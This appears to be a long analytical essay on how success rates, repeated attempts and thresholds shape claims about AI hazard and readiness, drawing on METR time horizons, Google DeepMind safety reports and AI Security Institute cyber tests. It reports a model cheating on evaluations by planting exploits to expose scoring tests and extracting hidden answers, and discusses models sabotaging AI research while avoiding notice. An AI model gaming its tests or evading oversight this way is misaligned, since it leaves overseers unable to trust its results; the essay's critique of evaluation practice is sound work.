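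In the DeepMind results, two Gemini models had each failed all ten tries at each of four milestones in a task called "Implement paper", and Phuong and colleagues had put the chance of completing the whole task in one attempt below 1 in 2,700. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) used these results to ask how many tries, each at a single milestone, an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the forty failures are enough to conclude, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance stays within 1% for 185 tries. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, they are enough for only 10.

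The difference is large because an agent that starts over after a failure needs four successes in a row, whereas one that keeps its progress needs only four in total. Many hackers are closer to the second case, since a password they obtain one day may still work the next.

Even the figure of 10 depends on three assumptions that the tests didn't check: that the agent does no better after reaching a milestone by itself than after testers place it there, that it has no other route to the goal, and that no shared cause makes all the steps succeed together. For example, if a model has a 10% chance of knowing a trick that solves both steps of a two-step task, its chance of finishing is 10%, not the 1% that multiplication gives. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say that their figures depend on these assumptions, and that the main danger of misusing the figures is false reassurance.

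### Proving dependability

To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, testers need 299 attempts with no failures. If the agent fails once, they need 473 attempts in total, and if it fails twice, they need 628.

A good agent may well fail a test that requires 299 successes in a row. One that succeeds 99.5% of the time has only about a 22% chance of passing, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a 74% chance. To have a 95% chance of passing, an agent would have to fail less than once in 5,000 attempts. A company that requires this test will therefore reject many agents that meet its standard.

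Some recommended tests are much shorter. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), a paper on building agents from written specifications, recommends 50 runs without a failure for high-risk functions such as handling personal data. Passing shows only that the agent succeeds more than about 94% of the time. An agent that fails 1% of the time would pass about 60% of the time. The paper didn't try out the recommendation, and it notes that repeating each test would multiply the running time, which was already 30 to 60 minutes for a single version.

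*AgentAssay* (2026) lets testers return a verdict of "inconclusive". In its example, an agent tested 50 times has to succeed at least 85% of the time. The lower bound of the confidence interval for its success rate is 78.9%, so the test doesn't confirm that the agent meets the threshold. An honest report would often have to use this verdict, for claims about hazards as well as claims about readiness.

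Small improvements are also hard to detect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a two-point difference between agents takes about 9 complete passes through a benchmark for each agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. An upgrade from 98% to 99% success halves the failures, but a company could easily miss it.

Repeating the same tasks doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent always fails at one kind of task in twenty and always succeeds at the rest. If testers choose 30 tasks at random and run each ten times, there is a 21% chance that all 300 runs will succeed. If they choose 300 different tasks at random and run each once, the chance is practically zero.

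METR does not publish a 99% time horizon, partly because of the testing it would take. In its January note, METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks for each band of task lengths, since a narrower set might leave out the kind of task that agents fail in real use. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% of tasks were impossible because of a mistake in the instructions or scoring, a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

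METR adds on its running page that measuring 99% horizons would require very short tasks, which are harder to design and harder to time people on. It expects 99% horizons to follow a trend similar to those at 50% and 80%, but that is an extrapolation. Even the 50% horizons are imprecise. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

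Showing that a model has a capability takes little testing. Showing that it lacks one, or that it succeeds dependably, takes hundreds of attempts in each case, and the result still covers only the tasks and set-ups that the testers thought to include. Developers would most like to make these last two claims, because showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability lets them release it without extra safeguards, and showing that it is dependable lets them sell it for unsupervised work.

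## How one score supports both readings

Testers who make hundreds of attempts often publish a single average. One reader can take that average as a sign of danger and another as a sign that the system isn't ready. Who is right depends on how the successes were spread across the tasks.

Imagine two agents that each attempt every task in a benchmark ten times and score 50%. The all-or-nothing agent solves half the tasks on every attempt and never solves the rest. The coin-toss agent solves each task on half of its attempts.

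| Agent | Average success rate | At-least-once rate, 10 attempts | Every-time rate, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Coin-toss | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A manager would choose the all-or-nothing agent, as long as she can find out which tasks it solves. An attacker who needs one particular task done would choose the coin-toss agent, which will almost certainly succeed within ten attempts. The all-or-nothing agent has an even chance of being able to do that task, and retrying doesn't improve the odds.

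Someone who sees only the 50% can't tell which agent produced it, but the testers easily can. If each agent tries every task twice, the all-or-nothing agent never gets one success and one failure on the same task, while the coin-toss agent gets this mixed result on about half the tasks. The chance that the coin-toss agent gets no mixed results on 20 tasks is about one in a million. The testers' records are therefore usually enough to identify the agent, but averaging the results removes that information.

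### Always, never and sometimes

METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, were a mixture of the two patterns. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

These shares give an at-least-once rate of about 67% and an every-time rate of about 33%. With METR's usual six attempts per task, the all-or-nothing agent would score 50% on both measures, and the coin-toss agent would score 98% at least once and 2% every time. GPT-5's rates were therefore about a third of the way from the all-or-nothing agent's to the coin-toss agent's. Someone who saw only the 50% figure would overestimate how much retrying helped on tasks of this length, and would underestimate how much a manager could delegate if they knew which tasks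 were in the dependable third.

Six attempts are too few, though, to show that an agent always or never solves a task. An agent that succeeds at a task 2% of the time has an 89% chance of failing six times in a row, so an attacker with a hundred attempts might solve some of the tasks GPT-5 never solved.

### A month-long horizon at 50%

METR's best-known figure has supported both readings, sometimes in METR's own writing. Kwa and colleagues chose a 50% horizon of one month (about 167 working hours) as the threshold for forecasting when AI systems would become capable of "catastrophic actions" and when they would produce large economic value. They wrote that it "intuitively seems" that a system with such a horizon would transform society, even at 50% reliability, and added that the system might be proficient in capabilities that "could threaten society with catastrophic harm".

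METR's January 2026 note, which sets a 98% bar for some kinds of work, warns against treating a 50% time horizon as evidence of dependable success. For example, an agent with a four-hour horizon at 50% can't be trusted with every job that takes a person less than four hours.

The two statements are compatible if occasional success is enough for a hazard. An agent that completes a month-long harmful project half the time needs two attempts on average to succeed. But Kwa and colleagues offer the link to catastrophic harm as an intuition and don't analyze a particular threat. They also acknowledge that very few of their tasks punish a single mistake, whereas an attack on a monitored network might. The January note adds that all of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration, so it isn't clear what a month-long horizon on such tasks would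 mean outside the test.

The 50% mark is harder to defend as a measure of economic value, because checking a month of work may take days. Real work also tends to be messier than the tests. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or success criteria that a program can't check. The average task had 3.2 of the 16, while writing a good research paper would involve between 9 and 15. For tasks of the same length, each additional kind lowered the agents' success rate by roughly 8 percentage points.

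### Two products in one figure

The choice of a 50% success rate became a public dispute in May 2026, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. Some commentators said that the model had broken the chart because it solved nearly all the tasks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that this was true only at an "arbitrary" 50%, and that the tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. He considers reliability the main problem with generative AI and argues that a chart based on 50% success doesn't address it.

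In a comment on the same page, a reader made the objection more sharply than Marcus did. They said a system that succeeds at 16-hour tasks half the time is two different products. It is transformative for researchers who check every result and keep the good ones, but a disaster for a company that sends the results straight to customers and so needs a success rate of somewhere between 95% and 99.9%.

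The reader is right about the two products, and an attacker who can see which exploit worked belongs in the same group as the researchers. But METR also publishes 80% horizons, as Marcus mentions, so the reader is wrong that it measures only the 50% line.

Marcus's comparison with near-perfect reliability also leaves out how often people fail. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, points out that the professionals METR hired succeeded in only about half of their attempts at one-hour tasks. That makes an agent's 50% look less bad, but Ho doesn't think the comparison excuses it, because many of the human failures had causes that don't apply to an agent, such as boredom, interruptions, or a payment scheme that rewarded people for giving up early and moving on.

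### Converting one horizon into another

If there were a fixed relationship between the 50% horizon and horizons at other success rates, one figure would be enough for everyone. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple one. He assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the minutes measured in human working time. The success rate then falls with task length in the way that a radioactive sample decays:

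p = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 12.5% of six-hour tasks. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives

t = h × log(0.8) / log(0.5) ≈ 0.32 × h

so the 80% horizon should always be about a third of the 50% horizon. The same calculation puts the 99% horizon at about a seventieth of it.

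The model can be tested on agents for which METR published both horizons. Kwa and colleagues report both for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the forum user tdko relayed METR's pairs for o3 and GPT-5. The 50% figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from METR's January note.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, Ord's model | 80% horizon, METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
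| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |

All four pairs come from METR's original set of tasks. When METR moved to a larger set in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of 33 models. The new estimates differed somewhat from the old ones, though they generally fell within the old confidence intervals, so a 50% horizon from one set should not be combined with an 80% horizon from the other. The figures for later models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, come from the larger set.

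Ord's model is roughly right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but becomes steadily less accurate for later models. For Opus 4.5, it predicts an 80% horizon more than three times the 27 minutes METR measured. Uncertainty in the 50% horizon doesn't explain the error, because even the bottom of its confidence interval, 1 hour 49 minutes, gives a prediction of 35 minutes. The error is dangerous for a manager because it understates the failure rate. On 27-minute tasks, Ord's model predicts that Opus 4.5 fails about 6% of the time, while METR's curve puts it at 20%.

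Ord has since accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who found that the failure rate per minute falls as tasks get longer. We would expect this if agents resemble the all-or-nothing agent. Some tasks are beyond the agent however short they are, which lowers its success rate on short tasks, and it is fairly dependable on the long tasks it can do at all.

The choice of model matters even more at very high and very low success rates, which readiness and hazard claims respectively depend on. METR's curve, drawn through the two measured horizons for Opus 4.5, gives a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds, while Ord's model gives about 4 minutes. At a 10% success rate, METR's curve gives about 200 hours and Ord's model 16. The original tasks were no longer than about 30 hours, so the 200-hour figure is far outside the data. A company deciding what to automate and a safety team asking what an attacker could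 achieve in ten tries would both be relying on the assumed shape of a curve.

### The gap between the two thresholds

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon did not quite double. One person could therefore describe 2025 as a year of extraordinary progress, while another could describe it as a year of modest growth in the length of tasks that models complete dependably.

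People can easily switch thresholds when they check a forecast. In August 2025, tdko compared GPT-5's 25-minute horizon at 80% success with a scenario in *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, which put the horizon at four hours by the end of the year. He doubted that any model would reach four hours by then. Opus 4.5 then reached 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, so anyone who quoted the longer figure to show that the forecast was right would have replaced the 80% threshold with the 50% one.

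The threshold also changes when people would act. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% and 80% horizons both doubled about every seven months. The 80% horizon is typically a fifth as long, so at that pace it takes about 16 months to reach the current 50% horizon. A government that waited for a month-long horizon at 80% before restricting models would act about 16 months later than one that used 50%. With a gap as wide as the one for Opus 4.5, the delay would be about two years.

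Some of the widening may only reflect the flattening of the fitted curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* suggests another reason for caution. It refits METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs, and finds almost no rise in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes, the range that contains all four 80% horizons in the table. If a 5-minute task is about as hard for an agent as a 25-minute one, a small change in the agent's success rate can change its 80% horizon a lot.

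The 50% horizons had thin data too. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original set took people between one and four hours, the range where the best models were improving in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks and on none of the six that took two to four hours, most of which were hacking contests. The curve put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. That figure would make a manager too pessimistic about giving the model a 90-minute job and too optimistic about giving it a three-hour one.

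Such problems affect the trend less. A METR employee replied to the essay that other curves also produce exponential growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation he tried. He also found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But a safety threshold or a decision to delegate depends on a particular model's horizon, which is less certain than the trend.

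### Checkable work and other work

A program scores METR's tasks, so they resemble writing an exploit, where the attacker can see whether it works, more than choosing a research direction. In its November 2026 update, METR included tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America, one asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long horizon on checkable tasks is therefore better evidence about some hazards than about much of the work a company might want to hand over to a model.

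Figures from inside companies support the same conclusion. OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks, so the task length at which they succeeded half the time was about three hours or less. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such data with METR's chart and argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predict. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's staff choose the agents' tasks and may assign harder ones as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate even as ability rose.

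### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

All of these figures rest on an agreed definition of success. In a June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the 50% horizon depended mostly on that definition. The agent cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would be used to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

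| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the lowest roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest is nearly seven working weeks, well beyond the one-month horizon that Kwa and colleagues associated with catastrophic harm. The same attempts therefore put the model either far below that horizon or far above it.

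For a readiness claim, cheating has to count as failure. It is worse than an ordinary failure because the result passes an automatic check even though the agent hasn't done the work. For a hazard claim, stealing an answer is like finding the encryption key that testers forgot to delete. Both show a skill other than the one under test, and that skill matters to anyone worried about an agent escaping its restrictions. The 270-hour figure measures neither skill, because it gives the length of the tasks that the agent avoided doing.

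METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores. This judgment is plausible, but Sol's developer, OpenAI, supplied those scores, and its communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR says that their review didn't change its conclusions.

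### What a report needs to contain

Suppose an agent makes six attempts at each of 24 tasks, at $5 an attempt, and succeeds in 72 of the 144. Its success rate is 50% and its expected cost per success is $10, but neither figure is much use to the safety team or the operations team. A breakdown by task is more helpful to both.

| Tasks | Successes in six attempts at each | Total cost | Cost per success |
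|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 on every task | $240 | $5 |
| 8 | 1 to 5 on each, 24 in total | $240 | $10 |
| 8 | None | $240 | No success after $30 per task |

The safety team can see that the agent can do 16 of the tasks and that a few retries will produce a success on many of them. The operations team can see that only eight tasks are candidates for unsupervised work. The number of attempts limits what either team can claim. At 95% confidence, the true success rate could be as high as 39% on any one of the eight unsolved tasks and as low as 61% on any one of the eight that the agent always solved.

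Costs are useful only if readers can connect them to results. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 of agent work a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Readers can't calculate the cost per finished task from that figure and a success rate, because the number of attempts is missing.

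A report should also give results for more than one threshold. For a time horizon, it should give at least the 50% and 80% figures from the same set of tasks, along with the observed success rates for each range of task lengths, so readers can see where the curve departs from the data. For repeated attempts, it should give both the at-least-once rate and the every-time rate. OpenAI's 62.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra on spreadsheet questions is an every-time rate, and from that figure alone, the at-least-once rate could be anywhere from 62.5% to 100%.

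Readers also need to know which attempts the testers left out or re-scored. IBTimes UK reports that when OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. If those nine were harder or easier than the rest, the two averages are not directly comparable.

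## What developers and evaluators count as success in hazard tests

Before testers decide which tasks to include in an average, they decide what counts as a success. Developers and outside evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities use four kinds of standard for this.

- Success at least once: a task counts as solved if any one of a set number of attempts succeeds.
- Success at a fixed rate: the agent has to succeed in a stated share of attempts, such as 50% or 80%. Some testers ask for "reliable" or "consistent" success without giving a number.
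- Replacement of a human worker: the system has to do a job that people do now, with nobody filling in the parts it can't manage.
- A measured effect on the world: testers estimate how much the system changes what people achieve, or how fast something happens, compared with the same situation without it.

These standards don't form a simple scale from lax to strict. For example, a chat model that gets a novice past one hard step may have a large effect even if it can't replace anyone. An agent that can replace a worker may add little danger if criminals can already buy software that does the same job. All four standards appear in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers a single model.

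### One success in 75 attempts

Google's framework sets capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for several kinds of severe harm. A model reaches the cyberattack threshold if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", where uplift means help beyond what attackers would have without generative AI. To judge how much help would matter, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years. It asked specialists what each phase had cost the attackers and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. The threshold therefore depends on how much cheaper a model would make a serious attack in the real world.

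Google DeepMind and an outside firm wrote 50 hacking challenges in which an agent has to "capture the flag", a hidden piece of text that proves it got in. The 12 hardest are at the level of an experienced professional. Most of the challenges test only a single difficult step, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Google DeepMind gives the model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counts it as solved if at least one succeeds. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models.

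The Gemini 2.0 models had 10 to 30 attempts at each challenge, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100, Gemini 2.5 Flash had 200 and Gemini 3 Pro had 75. If an agent succeeds at a challenge 1% of the time, the challenge has a 10% chance of counting as solved after 10 attempts, 53% after 75 and 87% after 200. Google DeepMind says its results aren't strictly comparable across models, and that Gemini 3 Pro also had longer attempts and better tools. Those might explain some of its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the number of attempts can't, because Gemini 3 Pro had fewer.

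In the score of 11 out of 12, a challenge the model solved once in 75 attempts counts the same as one it solved every time, so the score doesn't show how often the model solved each challenge. With one success in 75 attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 14 (95% confidence interval), so an attacker might need about a dozen attempts or several thousand. Google DeepMind must already have the number of successes for each challenge, and publishing it would let readers work out the cost per success.

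The at-least-once standard suits most of these challenges, because an attacker can usually test an exploit on a private copy of the software. It suits operational security, one of the four skills in the test set, less well. Operational security means staying hidden during and after an attack, and a hacker who manages this once in 75 attempts has been detected in the other 74.

Two of the 11 successes came from shortcuts that the testers hadn't intended. Specialists read the records, judged that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier, and concluded that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way. Google DeepMind counted both successes as a precaution, which is reasonable for a hazard claim. Without them, the model would still have had nine successes to its predecessors' six.

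### Above the alert threshold, below the capability threshold

Gemini 3 Pro scored 11 out of 12 and passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but Google DeepMind concluded that it hadn't reached the capability threshold. These results are consistent because the thresholds serve different purposes and the company used different tests for each.

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), if a model is below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of testing will reach the capability threshold. Once a model passes the alert threshold, the company can no longer rely on that assumption and has to look more closely, though the model may still be some way from being dangerous.

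The closer look at Gemini 3 Pro used 13 harder challenges. Each simulates a whole attack with several stages, such as scouting a target, exploiting a flaw, mapping the network behind it, and exploiting a second flaw. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them from start to finish.

An agent given many attempts can easily succeed at every stage of an attack when the stages are tested separately, yet never complete the whole attack. Suppose it succeeds 10% of the time at each of four stages. With 75 attempts at each stage separately, it is almost certain to succeed at least once at each. Its chance of getting through all four in a row is 1 in 10,000 per attempt, so it has less than a 1% chance of completing the chain in 75 attempts.

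Zero out of 13 is still weaker evidence than it looks. Google DeepMind called the results preliminary and didn't say how many attempts it made at the new challenges. If it made 75 attempts at each, the true success rate on any one challenge could be as high as 3.9%, or about one in 26.

A larger problem is that the new challenges require the agent to carry out an attack alone, whereas the threshold concerns how much the model helps attackers. A competent hacker could have Gemini 3 Pro write an exploit, which it can evidently do at least sometimes, and do the rest of the attack without it. Google DeepMind writes that AI would reduce the resources an attack needs through "full or partial automation" of the key skills. An agent's failure to automate the whole attack therefore can't show that partial automation saves too little to matter.

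The specialists' cost estimates could answer that question, and the company says it used them to interpret the test results, but it doesn't publish a figure for how much Gemini 3 Pro would cut the cost of an attack. It added safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks as a precaution, so the verdict matters less than if it had released the model without them.

Google DeepMind also includes a safety margin in its verdicts to allow for the limits of its tests and its models of how attacks happen. If it can't rule out that an AI model has reached a capability threshold, it treats the model as if it had. The threshold is high, since it requires additional severe harm, but the company needs little confidence that a model has reached it before acting. This policy fits the view that missing a dangerous model is much worse than raising a false alarm.

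### The best of 16 attempts at research engineering

Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench to test whether a model could speed up AI research. RE-Bench has seven machine-learning tasks that each take a human engineer several hours, and DeepMind leaves out two that need internet access. Scores are relative to a human-written solution, which scores 1.

The company imagines an agent with 32 hours for each task, split into 16 two-hour attempts. The testers make 24 attempts, repeatedly draw samples of 16 from them, and keep the best score in each sample. The spread of these best scores gives a range for what an agent could achieve in 32 hours. An agent that matches the human solution in one attempt in ten has an 81% chance of matching it at least once in 16.

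One task, the Scaling Law Experiment, is an exception. The agent doesn't see its scores on this task, so it can't know which of its 16 attempts to hand in, and the testers average all the scores instead. This is a sound choice, because repeated attempts help only someone who can recognise a success. In the cyber tests, capturing the flag confirms the success, so they need no such exception.

Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on the Scaling Law Experiment and on a task to speed up a training script, and about the same on the others. Its average score was 1.04, slightly better than the human solutions, yet Google DeepMind describes it as "substantially below" the alert threshold. A high threshold makes sense, because finishing a task of a few hours is far from running a research programme. But the company doesn't give the threshold's value in this report or in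 the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so nobody outside it can tell how far below the threshold the model scored.

### Replacing a whole research team

The capability threshold for automation is higher still. A model reaches it if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on improving AI, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". "Any team" could mean every such team or just one. The difference is large because a team that tunes training scripts would be much easier to replace than one that chooses research directions.

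This hazard claim would also work as a readiness claim. If a system does all of a team's work, nobody on the team is left to catch its mistakes, so either it has to be dependable or a machine has to be able to check its results cheaply. The wording doesn't specify a success rate. A system that failed half the time could qualify if a program discarded the failures and the total cost, including retries, stayed near the cost of the team.

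Whether replacement is the right standard depends on which danger the company has in mind. Google DeepMind lists several, including AI progress too fast for institutions to adapt to, growing dependence on systems that nobody has reason to trust, and hostile groups finding it easier to develop dangerous AI. All of these could arise before full automation. If a model did 80% of a team's work and people did the remaining 20%, the team could work up to five times as fast, so AI progress could speed up sharply before the model reached the threshold.

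A companion threshold covers that case. A model reaches it when people have used it to speed up AI development, resulting in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates." This standard requires a measured effect on the world, and it fits the danger of runaway progress better than the replacement standard does. Its weakness is that a company can confirm the speedup only after it happens. Google DeepMind therefore uses RE-Bench as an early indicator for both thresholds. Because Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold for automation, the company concluded that the model couldn't substantially speed up AI progress. That inference is shaky, since a tool can make researchers much faster without being able to do their jobs.

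Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company's own testers do, so its tests have to be conservative. The company makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect any other group to try significantly harder than it does, so it may rely partly on its own records of how much AI is speeding up its work. This is sensible for legitimate use of the model, since Google would probably see the effect first. It is less convincing for a stolen copy, because the Gemini 3 Pro report says that most of the dangers in this area involve well-resourced groups.

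### Sabotage that the model can't do "reliably"

A model that helps with a company's AI research could also sabotage it. Google DeepMind's specialists agreed with outside evaluators that Gemini 3 Pro was unlikely to cause a catastrophe this way on its own. They noted that the model "cannot yet reliably execute end-to-end complex sabotage workflows without intervention".

The company treated one success in 75 as enough to count a hacking challenge as solved, but treated unreliable sabotage as a reason for reassurance. Both standards could be right, because a saboteur inside a company may get caught. Suppose an agent succeeds at 5% of its attempts and keeps trying until it succeeds or someone notices a failure. If people notice half the failures, it has about a 10% chance of succeeding before they catch it. If they notice one failure in a hundred, the chance is about 84%. A failed act of sabotage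 may look like an ordinary bug, and a company might give its agents thousands of tasks a week, so "not reliably" is reassuring only if somebody is likely to spot the failures.

Google DeepMind separately judged that Gemini 3 Pro wasn't good enough at avoiding notice or understanding its own situation to cause severe harm through deception. That judgement supports the conclusion better than the remark about reliability does, because a model that is easily caught doesn't get many attempts at sabotage. If a later model became stealthier without becoming more reliable, there would be much less reason for reassurance, even though the remark about reliability would still be true.

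### Effects on people

For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the capability threshold is again an effect on the world. A model reaches it if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause severe additional expected harm in scenarios that the company has worked out in advance. Specialists judge this without a fixed pass mark, weighing multiple-choice tests, open-ended questions, experts' attempts to extract dangerous help, and preliminary results from an outside laboratory trial with novices.

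The experts compared the model's answers with what someone could find on the web. Its answers on nuclear topics were generally accurate and usable, but the experts found little in them that wasn't already on the web. In the other three areas, the model mostly saved time. One accurate and usable answer about nuclear weapons would have been a success under an at-least-once standard, but it counts for little under the company's standard. The company's standard is right if the aim is to measure how much danger the model adds.

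A standard based on effects is hard to apply consistently. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier model, reached the alert threshold for these weapons. Google DeepMind couldn't at first rule out that it had also reached the capability threshold, but further analysis persuaded the company that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro then stayed below the alert threshold, although it did significantly better than earlier models on one set of biology questions and no worse on a test of virology troubleshooting. In between, the company had revised its framework to put more weight on expected real-world harm and less on capability in isolation. A reader who compared only the threshold results might think the newer model was less capable.

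Google DeepMind measured manipulation directly in a study of 610 people recruited online. Participants first gave their views on a topic. Some then talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, while others read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers recorded changes in participants' stated beliefs and whether they were willing to sign a petition or donate to a cause. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its largest odds ratio for a change in belief was 3.6. If 10% of people changed their minds after reading the flashcards, that would mean about 29% did so after talking to the chatbot.

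The threshold for manipulation, which the company calls exploratory, requires a model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings. This standard suits a campaign to sway a population, where the average effect on many people matters. It is a poor test for fraud, because a fraudster may write to a thousand bank employees and need only one to believe him.

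### Changes in later Gemini reports

According to its February 2026 model card, Gemini 3.1 Pro again passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the capability threshold. Google DeepMind did, however, account for running costs when it judged Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer. On that basis, the company found that the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without, and that results even with heavy spending didn't suggest greater capability. This approach is closer to Irregular's cost per success than to a count of challenges solved at least once, and it fits better with a threshold about making attacks cheaper.

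On RE-Bench, the average score rose from 1.04 to 1.27. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut a script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Google DeepMind still placed the model below the alert threshold. It also tested whether the model could work out and use facts about its own circumstances. The model succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. Because its results on the others were inconsistent, the company concluded that it hadn't reached the alert threshold for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The company set a stricter standard for success here than in its hacking tests, where a single success was enough.

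The April 2026 version of the framework added a lower tier of thresholds, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers a model with enough stealth and situational awareness that, without safeguards, the company "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. The Gemini 3 Pro report had used almost the same words to define a full capability threshold. Google DeepMind also allows itself to update an alert threshold after a model passes it, if the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the capability threshold. That is defensible, since an alert that every new model triggers isn't useful, but outsiders can't check the decision unless they know the old and new values.

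Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has separate sections on elicitation and on the new lower tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached any capability threshold. But in the safety summary of the new model's card, Google says it cannot rule out various thresholds, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. He also complained that the 217-page safety report often gave scores without any way to tell what they meant.

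### The AI Security Institute's simulated attack

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps from scouting to full control. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

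The institute calls the simulation solved, which is an at-least-once standard, but it also publishes the number of attempts, so readers can apply another standard. At a 30% success rate, an attacker would need a little over three attempts on average and would have a 97% chance of succeeding within ten. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, so a completed attack would use at most about 333 million tokens on average. These figures are rough because they come from only ten attempts. As with the three successes in ten in the invented laboratory, the true success rate could be between about 7% and 65%, so the average number of attempts needed could be between two and 15.

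Nobody defends the simulated network, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The institute therefore claims only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, and says it can't be sure about well-defended ones. Occasional success is the right standard for weakly defended networks, but on an actively monitored network the seven failures might alert the defenders. The institute plans to add monitoring and real-time responses to future simulations.

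The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to confirm the apparent doubling, because the confidence interval for six successes, from 26% to 88%, overlaps widely with the earlier one. The change was clearer on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which the older version never completed and the newer one completed in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

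### An 80% standard for the same skills

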